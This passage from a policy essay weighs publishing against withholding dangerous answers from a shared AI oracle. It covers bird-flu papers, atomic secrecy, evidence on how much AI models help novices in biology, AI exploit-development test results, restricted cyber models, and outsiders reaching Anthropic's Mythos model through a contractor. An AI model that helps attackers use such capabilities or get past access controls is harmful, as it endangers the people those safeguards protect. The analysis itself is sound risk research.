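Lewis and colleagues argue that the risk of sharing easily discovered information depends on who is likely to misuse it. If the likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, people can share it widely, because those groups already know it or soon will. If the likely misusers are many and unskilled, sharing it can be risky, because most of them could not have found it themselves. But publishing a superhuman answer would help both kinds of misuser, because even the sophisticated groups might not have found it for decades.

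The answer would also help defenders, who could not have found it either. This is a fair argument for openness, but it counts for less when attackers may be able to act sooner than defenders, as with the vaccine answer.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced at a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus, H5N1, contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by another method. Bird flu rarely passes between people but often kills those who catch it. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003.

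Both groups had written papers for major journals, and the United States government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government hoped to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Influenza researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment.

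In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting of influenza and public health specialists, who concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for restricting access, which would have required deciding who qualified, in which countries, and under whose law. The advisory board reconsidered at the end of March, after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by twelve to six for Fouchier's. It now thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and it had heard new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

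Both sides can cite this case. The board changed its mind about the facts of two papers but never adopted a principle that everything should be published, and six members still voted against publishing Fouchier's. Supporters of openness can point out that the people testing poultry and patients in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam most needed the details, and that withholding would have kept them waiting while officials in Washington drew up a list of who could see them.

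A group of states with a members-only record would already have a list of approved readers, which the American government lacked. But some of the countries with the most bird flu might not be on it. The board also intervened late, after Fouchier had described his result at a conference and newspapers had reported it. Lewis and colleagues argue that a late attempt at secrecy publicises the information it is meant to hide, and they want people to judge the hazard before doing the research. Members of the oracle body could do this more easily than a journal can, by agreeing which questions to forbid before anyone asks them.

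### Atomic secrets in stages

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 tried to avoid choosing between secrecy and openness. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, chaired the committee behind it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the consultants who did most of the work, including Oppenheimer. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the plants that made material for bombs. States could do less dangerous work under licence from the authority.

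The United States would have released its knowledge to this authority in steps. Delegates would first receive enough science to negotiate sensibly. The authority would then receive what it needed to take over each part of the work, and would learn how to build bombs only late in the process. Lilienthal's group expected that no atomic secrets would remain once the plan was fully working. They shared this goal with Bohr, but wanted controls in place before the United States released the most dangerous information.

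Under this approach, members would withhold the dangerous passage of the vaccine answer from everyone until they had stockpiled a defence or agreed to inspect each other's laboratories, and would then release it.

The plan was never tested. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised American version to the United Nations in June 1946, with added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first. Under the American timetable, the Soviets would have had to submit to international control while the Americans still had both the bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. Stalin might have refused any plan that involved inspectors, but the Soviet objection was still reasonable. It was a 1946 version of the openness reply, because the country proposing to withhold the secret was the one that held it.

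States that share an oracle could avoid this objection if they agreed on the stages before they asked the dangerous question. No member would then hold the answer while the others waited. The objection would still apply if one of them had already learned the answer from its own AI.

### Two AI models for vetted users

In 2026 two companies restricted AI systems because of what people could learn from them about software. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company gave access to nearly 50 organisations, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. It later invited about 150 more, among them power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers.

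Carlini and colleagues explained that more than 99% of the flaws they had found with the model still had no fix. They expect powerful AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, but they think attackers could gain in the short term if companies release such models carelessly. A restricted release gives defenders a head start. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, though the number repaired may be much lower. An attacker with the same model in April could have looked for the same flaws.

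OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. It announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model generally but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a wider group of defenders to follow. It admitted that its safeguards would at first hinder legitimate work more than it intended.

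Vetting can make a large difference to what users get from a model. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through ten simulated attacks, five times each, under the restrictions for different groups of users. Help Net Security reports that for users without special approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For approved defenders, they blocked 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. For approved attack-simulation teams, they blocked none, and 34 attempts succeeded. The low success rate for defenders is not in itself a failure, since a bank can fix its servers without launching a multi-stage attack.

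Security researchers say that OpenAI's limits put them at a disadvantage, according to a November TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Attackers can download other models and remove the safeguards. Anthropic accepts in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that defenders also need the most powerful tools, and it now offers vetted users three levels of access. The researchers' complaint is strongest if the freely available models are nearly as good as the restricted ones. If Mythos or Astra can find flaws that no downloadable model can, the restriction keeps something valuable from attackers, although some people did reach Mythos Preview without permission.

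The other half of the openness reply is harder to answer, because somebody still has access to what the public cannot have. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to the company's cyber models. Anthropic and the United States government jointly review applicants for Anthropic's highest level of access. A country without access knows that rival governments can use these models to search the software it runs for flaws, but it does not know what they have found. Those governments have something close to a secret advantage, and two American companies decide who gets it.

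These agencies can protect outsiders without showing them the flaws. OpenAI reports that the European agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that fixes for all four are now public, so anybody running that software can install them. But outsiders cannot tell whether an agency reported everything it found. A published fix also helps attackers locate the flaw it repairs, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into attacks while many users had yet to install the fix.

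Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write in a guide to biological information hazards that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher brings almost all the benefit of sharing and avoids most of the risk. The software's maker fits that description well for the server flaws, while the vaccine answer may have no equivalent person. But whoever takes the list to the maker will be able to read it, and the country where the maker has its headquarters may be one of the twenty.

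## How much a dangerous answer adds to what its reader can do

Twenty governments can read the shared record, and a thief may read it too. Supporters of publishing and supporters of withholding disagree about *uplift*, which is how much an answer raises its reader's chance of carrying out a harmful act. Supporters of publishing tend to think that text alone makes few people dangerous, because most harmful acts also take skill and equipment. Supporters of withholding fear that a superhuman answer would supply most of what a reader lacks.

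### What an answer leaves out

A harmful act usually takes knowledge of what to do, practised skill in doing it, and materials or equipment. An answer directly supplies only the knowledge.

As a rough model, suppose that these are separate hurdles and that the chance of success is the product of the chances of clearing each one. A lone reader with one chance in ten at every hurdle would succeed one time in a thousand. A perfect answer removes the first hurdle, which raises the chance to one in a hundred. A government laboratory might have only one chance in ten of working out the knowledge itself, but nine chances in ten at each of the other hurdles. The same answer raises its chance of success from about 8% to 81%. Both readers are now ten times as likely to succeed, but the lone reader is still very likely to fail.

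A figure such as "tenfold uplift" means little until we know who the reader is. Most members of the body would have trained scientists and well-equipped laboratories, which most thieves other than governments would lack.

The model is too simple in one respect, because an answer can also lower the other hurdles by teaching a skill or describing a method that needs less equipment. Lewis and colleagues warned about such information, and a superhuman oracle would be unusually good at producing it.

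### A bomb designed from the library

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn how far a small country could get without secret information. It chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, added a third later, and allowed them only published literature and unclassified technical help. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, gives an account of this *Nth Country Experiment*. (Officials used "Nth country" for whichever state got the bomb next.)

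The physicists had their final design after about three person-years of work. Nobody built the bomb, but according to one of them, a veteran weapons designer told them after their last briefing that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. James Frank, the laboratory's project editor, put the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also had an advantage over the wartime designers, because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

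According to estimates in an appendix to their report, the plants for making the bomb material would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. An oracle that supplied a finished design would therefore have saved the country three person-years of work but left it with nearly all of the expense. It might not have given the country a bomb any sooner, since a small team could finish the design while others were still building the plants.

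Frank also recalled a common belief after the Second World War that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on than that. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this point in a 1995 paper on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up from practice and colleagues but that written instructions leave out. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent a good deal. If they are right, Bostrom's remark that we cannot un-invent things is too strong.

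The Livermore experiment limits their claim somewhat. The three newcomers had no mentor, and the laboratory made them communicate with their overseers only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could give them hints. They still produced a credible design, but they never had to make anything, and hands-on skill would have mattered most in making the parts.

In March 1979 an American judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland that described the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified documents and interviews. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the weapon took a large industry and good scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed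 similar information, and the magazine published the article that November. It is hard to know whether the article helped anyone, because a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

The judge's distinction fits a shared record well. A criminal gang that stole a bomb design would still have no bomb, but the design might save time for a member with a nuclear industry, and a member that had secretly collected the material would need nothing else. The American Energy Department still censors most of the Livermore reports. The National Security Archive has appealed against some of the cuts, but it finds it hard to fault the judgment that design information deserves special protection.

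All of this evidence, however, concerns answers about how to design a bomb. If the oracle gave a much cheaper way to make the bomb material, its answer would lower the obstacle that has done most to keep bombs rare. Neither the experiment nor the court case shows how much such an answer would add to what its reader can do, and Bostrom's story of the easy bomb fairly describes the worst case.

### A laboratory trial with novices

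The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

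The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 without AI did so, and four of the 77 with it.

So few people succeeded that this result is weak evidence for or against an effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Their 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

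The AI group had a higher success rate than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and AI users who managed to grow cells did so about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see the hard part done.

The trial also left out the third hurdle, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. A real novice would face a harder job than they did.

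But the models date from mid-2025. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out how much of the failure was due to the AI. One task began with a decision made entirely on a computer. The original count suggested that 56 AI users had got this decision right and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded in the laboratory, so lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the rest. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which makes the success rate 41% among those with a workable plan. They also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

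Their reanalysis is directly relevant to an oracle, because a truthful one would give every reader a correct plan. The 29 people who had a correct plan are the closest match in the trial to readers of the vaccine answer, and 17 of them still failed. Because they got the plan right where others had not, they may have been more capable than average, so giving all 77 people a correct plan might have produced a success rate lower than their 41%.

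Researchers disagree about how long the missing skill takes to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people lump together very different skills. Handling equipment cleanly and following a protocol take weeks to learn, whereas diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the planners had expected to be difficult. But hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence in eight weeks, so the basic skills were not enough for that.

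Even a large uplift for novices might not raise the overall danger in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but a rise smaller than the uplift seems reasonable, since helping novices doesn't change the risk from accidents or from groups that were already skilled.

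Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Most of the newer human trials have involved only written work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with help from one of two models. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

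### What trained people gain

Hong's novices are a reasonable stand-in for an untrained thief but a poor one for a member state, which can give the vaccine answer to professional virologists.

The evidence on skilled readers is thinner and points the other way. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports a planning trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic ran the trial itself and tested only planning, so the trial shows that AI improves what experts write down, but not whether it improves what they could then do.

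*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Specialists in the relevant field would mostly gain speed and help with problems, and specialists in a neighbouring field might use AI to move into it.

A superhuman oracle should do more than speed up even the leading specialists, and they would need the least help applying the answer. On the rough model above, their other two hurdles are low, so nearly all of the danger depended on whether they had the knowledge.

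Members have a further advantage over thieves because they can ask the oracle another question when an experiment fails, although the other members will see it. A thief has only the stolen text and whatever ordinary AI is available.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is a much weaker claim than having seen it happen, and the laboratory trial came after those models.

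### Why software is different

Code runs the same way for a beginner as for an expert, so a reader who found a finished attack in the record would need to learn little to use it. But the list in our example contains only flaws, and turning a flaw into a working attack has traditionally required a specialist.

AI can now do much of that work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested Mythos Preview and other models on flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. One test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs website code in Chrome and many other programs. The models received the flawed version and the repair, and had to build an attack. For 21 of the flaws, Mythos Preview built an attack that took full control of the engine. No other model did this for any flaw under the same conditions, though one did it for two using proprietary supporting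 software.

In a second test, each model had two hours to work on each of 898 flaws from widely used programs, starting from a description of the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw 157 times. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, succeeded 15 times.

These are Anthropic's figures for its own models, although the researchers who built the first test checked that test's results. The second test normally ran with some standard defences switched off. Tests on known flaws also make it hard to tell whether a model worked out a solution or remembered one, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so they had Mythos Preview look for unknown flaws as well. In one case, about a thousand attempts on a single operating system together cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings. That is far less than a uranium plant costs, and many criminals could afford it.

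Breaking into a real network takes more than knowing one flaw. The attacker has to get in, find the valuable machines and react to what is there, and an answer written in advance cannot describe a network that nobody has mapped. But a model can do this part too. Without its restrictions, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in most of Anthropic's simulated attacks. The simulations presumably had no alert staff defending them, so the success rate against a well-run bank would be lower.

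Turning an answer into a software attack takes fairly little further work, and a reader with a good enough model may not notice it.

### When publishing helps attackers more

Uplift measures only how much an answer helps attackers, but defenders read answers too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The paper is about AI research, but most of its framework applies to an oracle's answers.

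They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, through rediscovery, and whether attackers can understand and apply it. The second question depends partly on *sufficiency*, their term for how much of what an attacker needs the publication contains, and on whether defensive knowledge can easily be turned to attack, as in the vaccine answer. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to spread.

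The readers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Suppose we score capability from 0 to 100, and a finding takes 30 to apply and 70 to discover. Readers between 30 and 70 gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two ways the zone can widen. Some knowledge is so hard to discover that hardly anyone could find it alone, which moves the upper limit towards 100. Other knowledge, such as ready-made attack code, is so easy to apply that the lower limit falls towards 0.

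An answer from a superhuman oracle could widen the zone at both ends. If no human could have found the server flaws and the answer includes the attack code, almost every reader is in the zone. But the lower limit for the bomb design stays high, however clearly the oracle writes.

The framework favours publishing software flaws, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that programmers can often write a fix in weeks, that the fix usually removes the problem completely, and that automatic updates distribute it. They contrasted this with biology, where all attempts to make a vaccine have failed for some viruses, and with nuclear weapons, where knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better shelter.

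That case for software has weakened since 2020, because AI finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them. One reason so few of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues found had been fixed by April 2026 is that professional reviewers confirm each serious report before it goes to the software's maker. They do this so that volunteers who maintain free software aren't overwhelmed. If the oracle's list contained thousands of flaws, the thirty days that banks needed in our earlier example would be optimistic. Publishing would give attackers all of the flaws on the first day, while defenders worked through them one by one.

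In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could reasonably say that research published without practical tools would be harder for less capable people to apply, though they added that others would often build the tools later. An AI model can now build some of those tools in a few hours, so leaving the attack code out of the server answer protects less than it would have in 2020.

Their framework covers deliberate misuse but not broader effects such as military instability, so we cannot use it to judge whether spreading an answer is better than letting one state keep it secret.

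### A rough ranking

Dangerous answers about software add the most to what a reader can do on their own, without further help. A list of software flaws gives a skilled reader most of what an attack requires, and finished attack code gives anyone nearly all of it.

Biology comes next, with a wide gap between readers. The vaccine answer would give an untrained thief a correct plan, but the thief's experiment would probably fail, whereas a member state with good laboratories could carry the plan out. The same answer can therefore provide low or high uplift, depending on who reads it.

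Nuclear weapon designs add the least to what a reader can do, because the material is so difficult to make. This ranking covers only the kinds of answer for which we have evidence. A single answer that removed the need for scarce material would rank first.

The ranking measures uplift, not harm. A small uplift to many readers of the vaccine answer might matter more than a large uplift to readers of the server list, because a pathogen could kill millions of people, while a successful attack on servers may cost a lot of money.

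### Whether the reader's own AI closes the gap

Readers of the record will have other AI models to help them, and these models are improving. In the second test described by Cheng and colleagues, a model must produce an attack from a description of a software flaw. Someone with the oracle's list and a model as strong as Mythos Preview would be in a similar position. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models that strong to become widely available within six to twelve months.

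Biology is harder to judge. AI already helps substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every AI model tested beat the median human expert on three tasks, one of which was writing code for laboratory robots. The models did worse where a task called for new reasoning.

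People don't get the full benefit of a model's abilities. On a test of practical virology problems, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. A novice who can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the next question misses out on much of the help.

The models are also unreliable over a whole project. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) found that current models can perform many of the separate steps in a common kind of genetic experiment, but do not dependably combine them into a plan that works. Their failed plans looked complete and well argued, and only someone who already knew the subject could see the mistake. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models were good at naming the right specialist biology program for a job but inconsistent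 at running it. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. The leading commercial models also refused many of the requests.

An oracle's answer would make up for some of these weaknesses because it would already contain the plan. The reader's own model would still have to explain the plan, adapt it and troubleshoot. The 17 people who failed with a workable plan in 2025 show how much depends on that support. A better model might have helped some of them succeed, but nobody has tested how many.

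Robots could eventually remove most of the need for practical laboratory skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI models turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People built it, prepared and restocked the chemicals, and dealt with some breakdowns. Its demonstrations used DNA and RNA without living cells, and Turner cautions that AutoDNA does not show that novices could do dangerous work.

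The uplift from an entry in the record can therefore change after the members publish it. The uplift from the server flaws falls as they are repaired, but the uplift from the vaccine answer may grow, because a thief who could do nothing with the dangerous passage in 2026 may keep the file until a laboratory like AutoDNA will take the order.

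## Whether a withheld answer stays withheld

The case for withholding an answer depends on how long it stays secret. If the members cut the dangerous passage from the vaccine answer and the passage reaches outsiders within a month, they have inconvenienced the vaccine's designers and gained almost nothing. If it stays hidden for twenty years, they may have prevented a disaster. Outsiders can learn a withheld answer if someone allowed to read it passes it on, if an outsider breaks in, or if someone else works out the same thing.

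### The spies at Los Alamos

The United States guarded the design of the atomic bomb about as carefully as anyone has guarded a secret. At the Los Alamos laboratory, security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail. They caught no spies there, as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015), and did not learn for about five years that there had been any.

At least four people spied on the atomic bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed on how the bomb was detonated and a sketch of it with important dimensions, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Two others were David Greenglass and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he decided to spy. The fourth, an engineer called Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years, until two historians described his role in an article that The Moscow Times (2019) reported. Because a leak can stay hidden for that long,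 any count of known leaks is a minimum.

The bomb secret had also leaked before Los Alamos existed. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and a Soviet agent in London got the report to Moscow by October. Nobody in Moscow acted on it, the historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, first saw the report about a year later.

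A stolen secret is useful only if the thief believes it. Doubt protected the British for a while, but it would do little to protect the list of server flaws, because a thief could test a flaw on a spare computer the same day.

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and much sooner than expected. Estimates of how much time spying saved are vague. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports Holloway's view that stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. If two years is right, better secrecy would have lengthened the gap from four years to six. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust what they received and redid all the work.

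Holloway said in 2018 that Soviet physicists were good enough to build the bomb without the spies, though more slowly. The Soviet Union was also short of uranium, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, many of them looking for uranium or mining it. In 1945 a Soviet mission found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That may be about half the time the whole spy network saved.

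Wellerstein adds that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, did not expect secrecy to keep the bomb from other countries forever. He wanted secrecy to make building one slower and more expensive for them. That is a sensible standard for the members to apply to withheld answers too.

### The chance that at least one member leaks

Suppose that M members hold a secret, that each has the same chance *l* of leaking it in a given year, and that their chances are independent. One member keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − *l*. Independent probabilities multiply, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − *l*)^M. The chance that at least one leaks is therefore

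1 − (1 − *l*)^M.

Suppose, for illustration, that *l* is 2%. With twenty members, the chance that at least one leaks the secret in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The secret would last about three years on average, and its chance of surviving ten years would be below 2%. A single holder with the same 2% would keep it for fifty years on average.

If a hundred officials in each member state can read an answer, and each has one chance in 5,000 of leaking it in a year, each state has about a 2% chance of a leak that year. With five hundred readers per state, that chance is nearly 10%, and the chance that at least one of the twenty states leaks the answer is about 86%. Only the total number of readers matters in this calculation, so twenty governments with a hundred readers each carry the same risk as four with five hundred each.

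The assumption of independence is doubtful. Fuchs and Greenglass used the same courier, Harry Gold, who confessed when the FBI caught him. Several of the spies came from the same left-wing circles. Members of an oracle body might also rely on the same contractor or buy the same storage system, so one failure could expose them all.

If leaks cluster like this, the formula overstates the risk for a given *l*. In the extreme case, where all the members leak together or not at all, the chance of at least one leak is 2% rather than 33%. But the members will not all have the same *l*, and a foreign intelligence service will look for the weakest. If nineteen members each have a 2% chance of leaking and the twentieth has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 52%. Expelling the twentieth member would cut that to about 32%, while halving the risk from each of the other nineteen would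 cut it only to about 42%.

The chance of a leak also depends on what the answer is. Few people would risk prison to pass on the fertiliser catalyst, but many more might do so for a vaccine that their government was keeping from poorer countries, and they might think it right. Wellerstein attributes Fuchs's spying to ideology, and apparently Hall's too, though he suspects that ego played a part with Hall. In old age Hall said he had wanted a balance of power. A members-only record that left out most of the world would give officials a similar reason to leak answers.

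### Outsiders on the first day

Even if the members guard their own officials well, the answer could still be stolen in a break-in. The best recent example involves an AI model rather than an answer.

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen.

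*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group also guessed where to find the model, using information that other hackers had taken from a different AI company. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for attacks. Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was investigating and had found no breach outside a supplier's systems.

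None of the 50 organisations seems to have been at fault, so counting them would have missed the actual weak point. David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that thousands of people at the admitted companies probably had access, and he thought that each new company made a leak more likely. Suppose there were 4,000 such people. At one chance in 5,000 a year each, a leak would occur on any particular day about once in 450 days. Outsiders got in on the first day. They may have been lucky, but it is more likely that one in 5,000 is far too low for a service with contractors, suppliers and a famous product. (Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only reason he gave was that a random online forum had managed it.)

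Anthropic could in principle cut off the intruders' access to Mythos, although the group reportedly still had it two weeks later, whereas nobody can take back an answer that a thief has copied. On the other hand, Mythos had to be online so that 50 organisations could use it, while members could keep a withheld answer on paper in a safe.

AI may make break-ins easier. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, relays an October report that AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. A small ministry in one of the twenty capitals would probably have weaker defenses than an AI company.

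### Google's secret quantum circuits

A withheld answer can become known without being stolen if someone else works it out. In 2026 Google tried to withhold a discovery while proving that it had made it, which is the closest thing we have to a test of withholding an answer.

The discovery concerned elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much else. A large enough quantum computer could break it. Nobody has built one, and defenders need to know how large it would have to be. Researchers measure this mainly in logical qubits, which are roughly the machine's working memory, and Toffoli gates, which are its resource-intensive operations. A circuit is the sequence of operations the machine would run.

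Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a much better circuit for the most important step of the attack. Gidney (2026) says in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that it cut the resources the attack needs by a factor of ten. He had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would take. This time he met objections. Capable quantum computers might exist within years (Gidney puts the chance between 10% and 50%), and some companies might not replace their vulnerable systems in time, in which case publishing the circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

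At the end of March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the whole attack would take at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or slightly more qubits and fewer gates. As a compromise, they withheld the circuits but published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that you have something with certain properties without showing it to them. Google ran a public checking program on its secret circuits and released a short certificate that anyone could use to confirm that the circuits had passed.

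Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the American government, and they urged other research teams to do the same. The plan was sensible because it would show defenders how urgent the problem was without giving attackers instructions.

Within three weeks, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits found mistakes in the proof's checking program that let him submit a circuit whose gates it would miscount. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presents a certificate for the absurd claim that a circuit needed no Toffoli gates, and Google's original software accepted it. Google corrected the program in mid-April, and its own claims about the circuits stood.

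Ryan's forgery did not reveal the circuits, but it matters for states that distrust each other. For about two weeks, anyone who had found the mistakes could have "proved" a quantum attack that did not exist. A member that accepted this kind of proof about a withheld answer would be trusting the programmers who wrote the checker.

The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, released his own circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that they use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer gates. Following earlier practice in the field, he published the full design and code so that others could reproduce the result. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says the secret lasted only a few days, but she may be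 thinking of the faulty proof, since Gidney congratulates Schrottenloher on being the first to match the circuits.

Meanwhile the company Eigen Labs had turned the problem into a public competition. According to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026), the competition used the checking program that Google had released with the proof. More than a hundred people took part, many with AI agents. By 26 July their best score, qubits multiplied by gates, was less than half of Google's.

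Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), who report the competition in *ECDSA.Fail*, warn that the comparison is not exact because their circuits and Google's solve slightly different versions of the task. The competition is also weaker evidence of rediscovery than Schrottenloher's paper, because entrants could read his design from the third day and Justin Drake co-wrote both the Google paper and the competition report.

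### Why Gidney now prefers to publish

Gidney thinks the secret could never have been kept. Google's circuits depended on a better way of multiplying numbers, which his team had published four months earlier in a paper on a different topic. Schrottenloher read that paper and saw that the method applied to the circuits.

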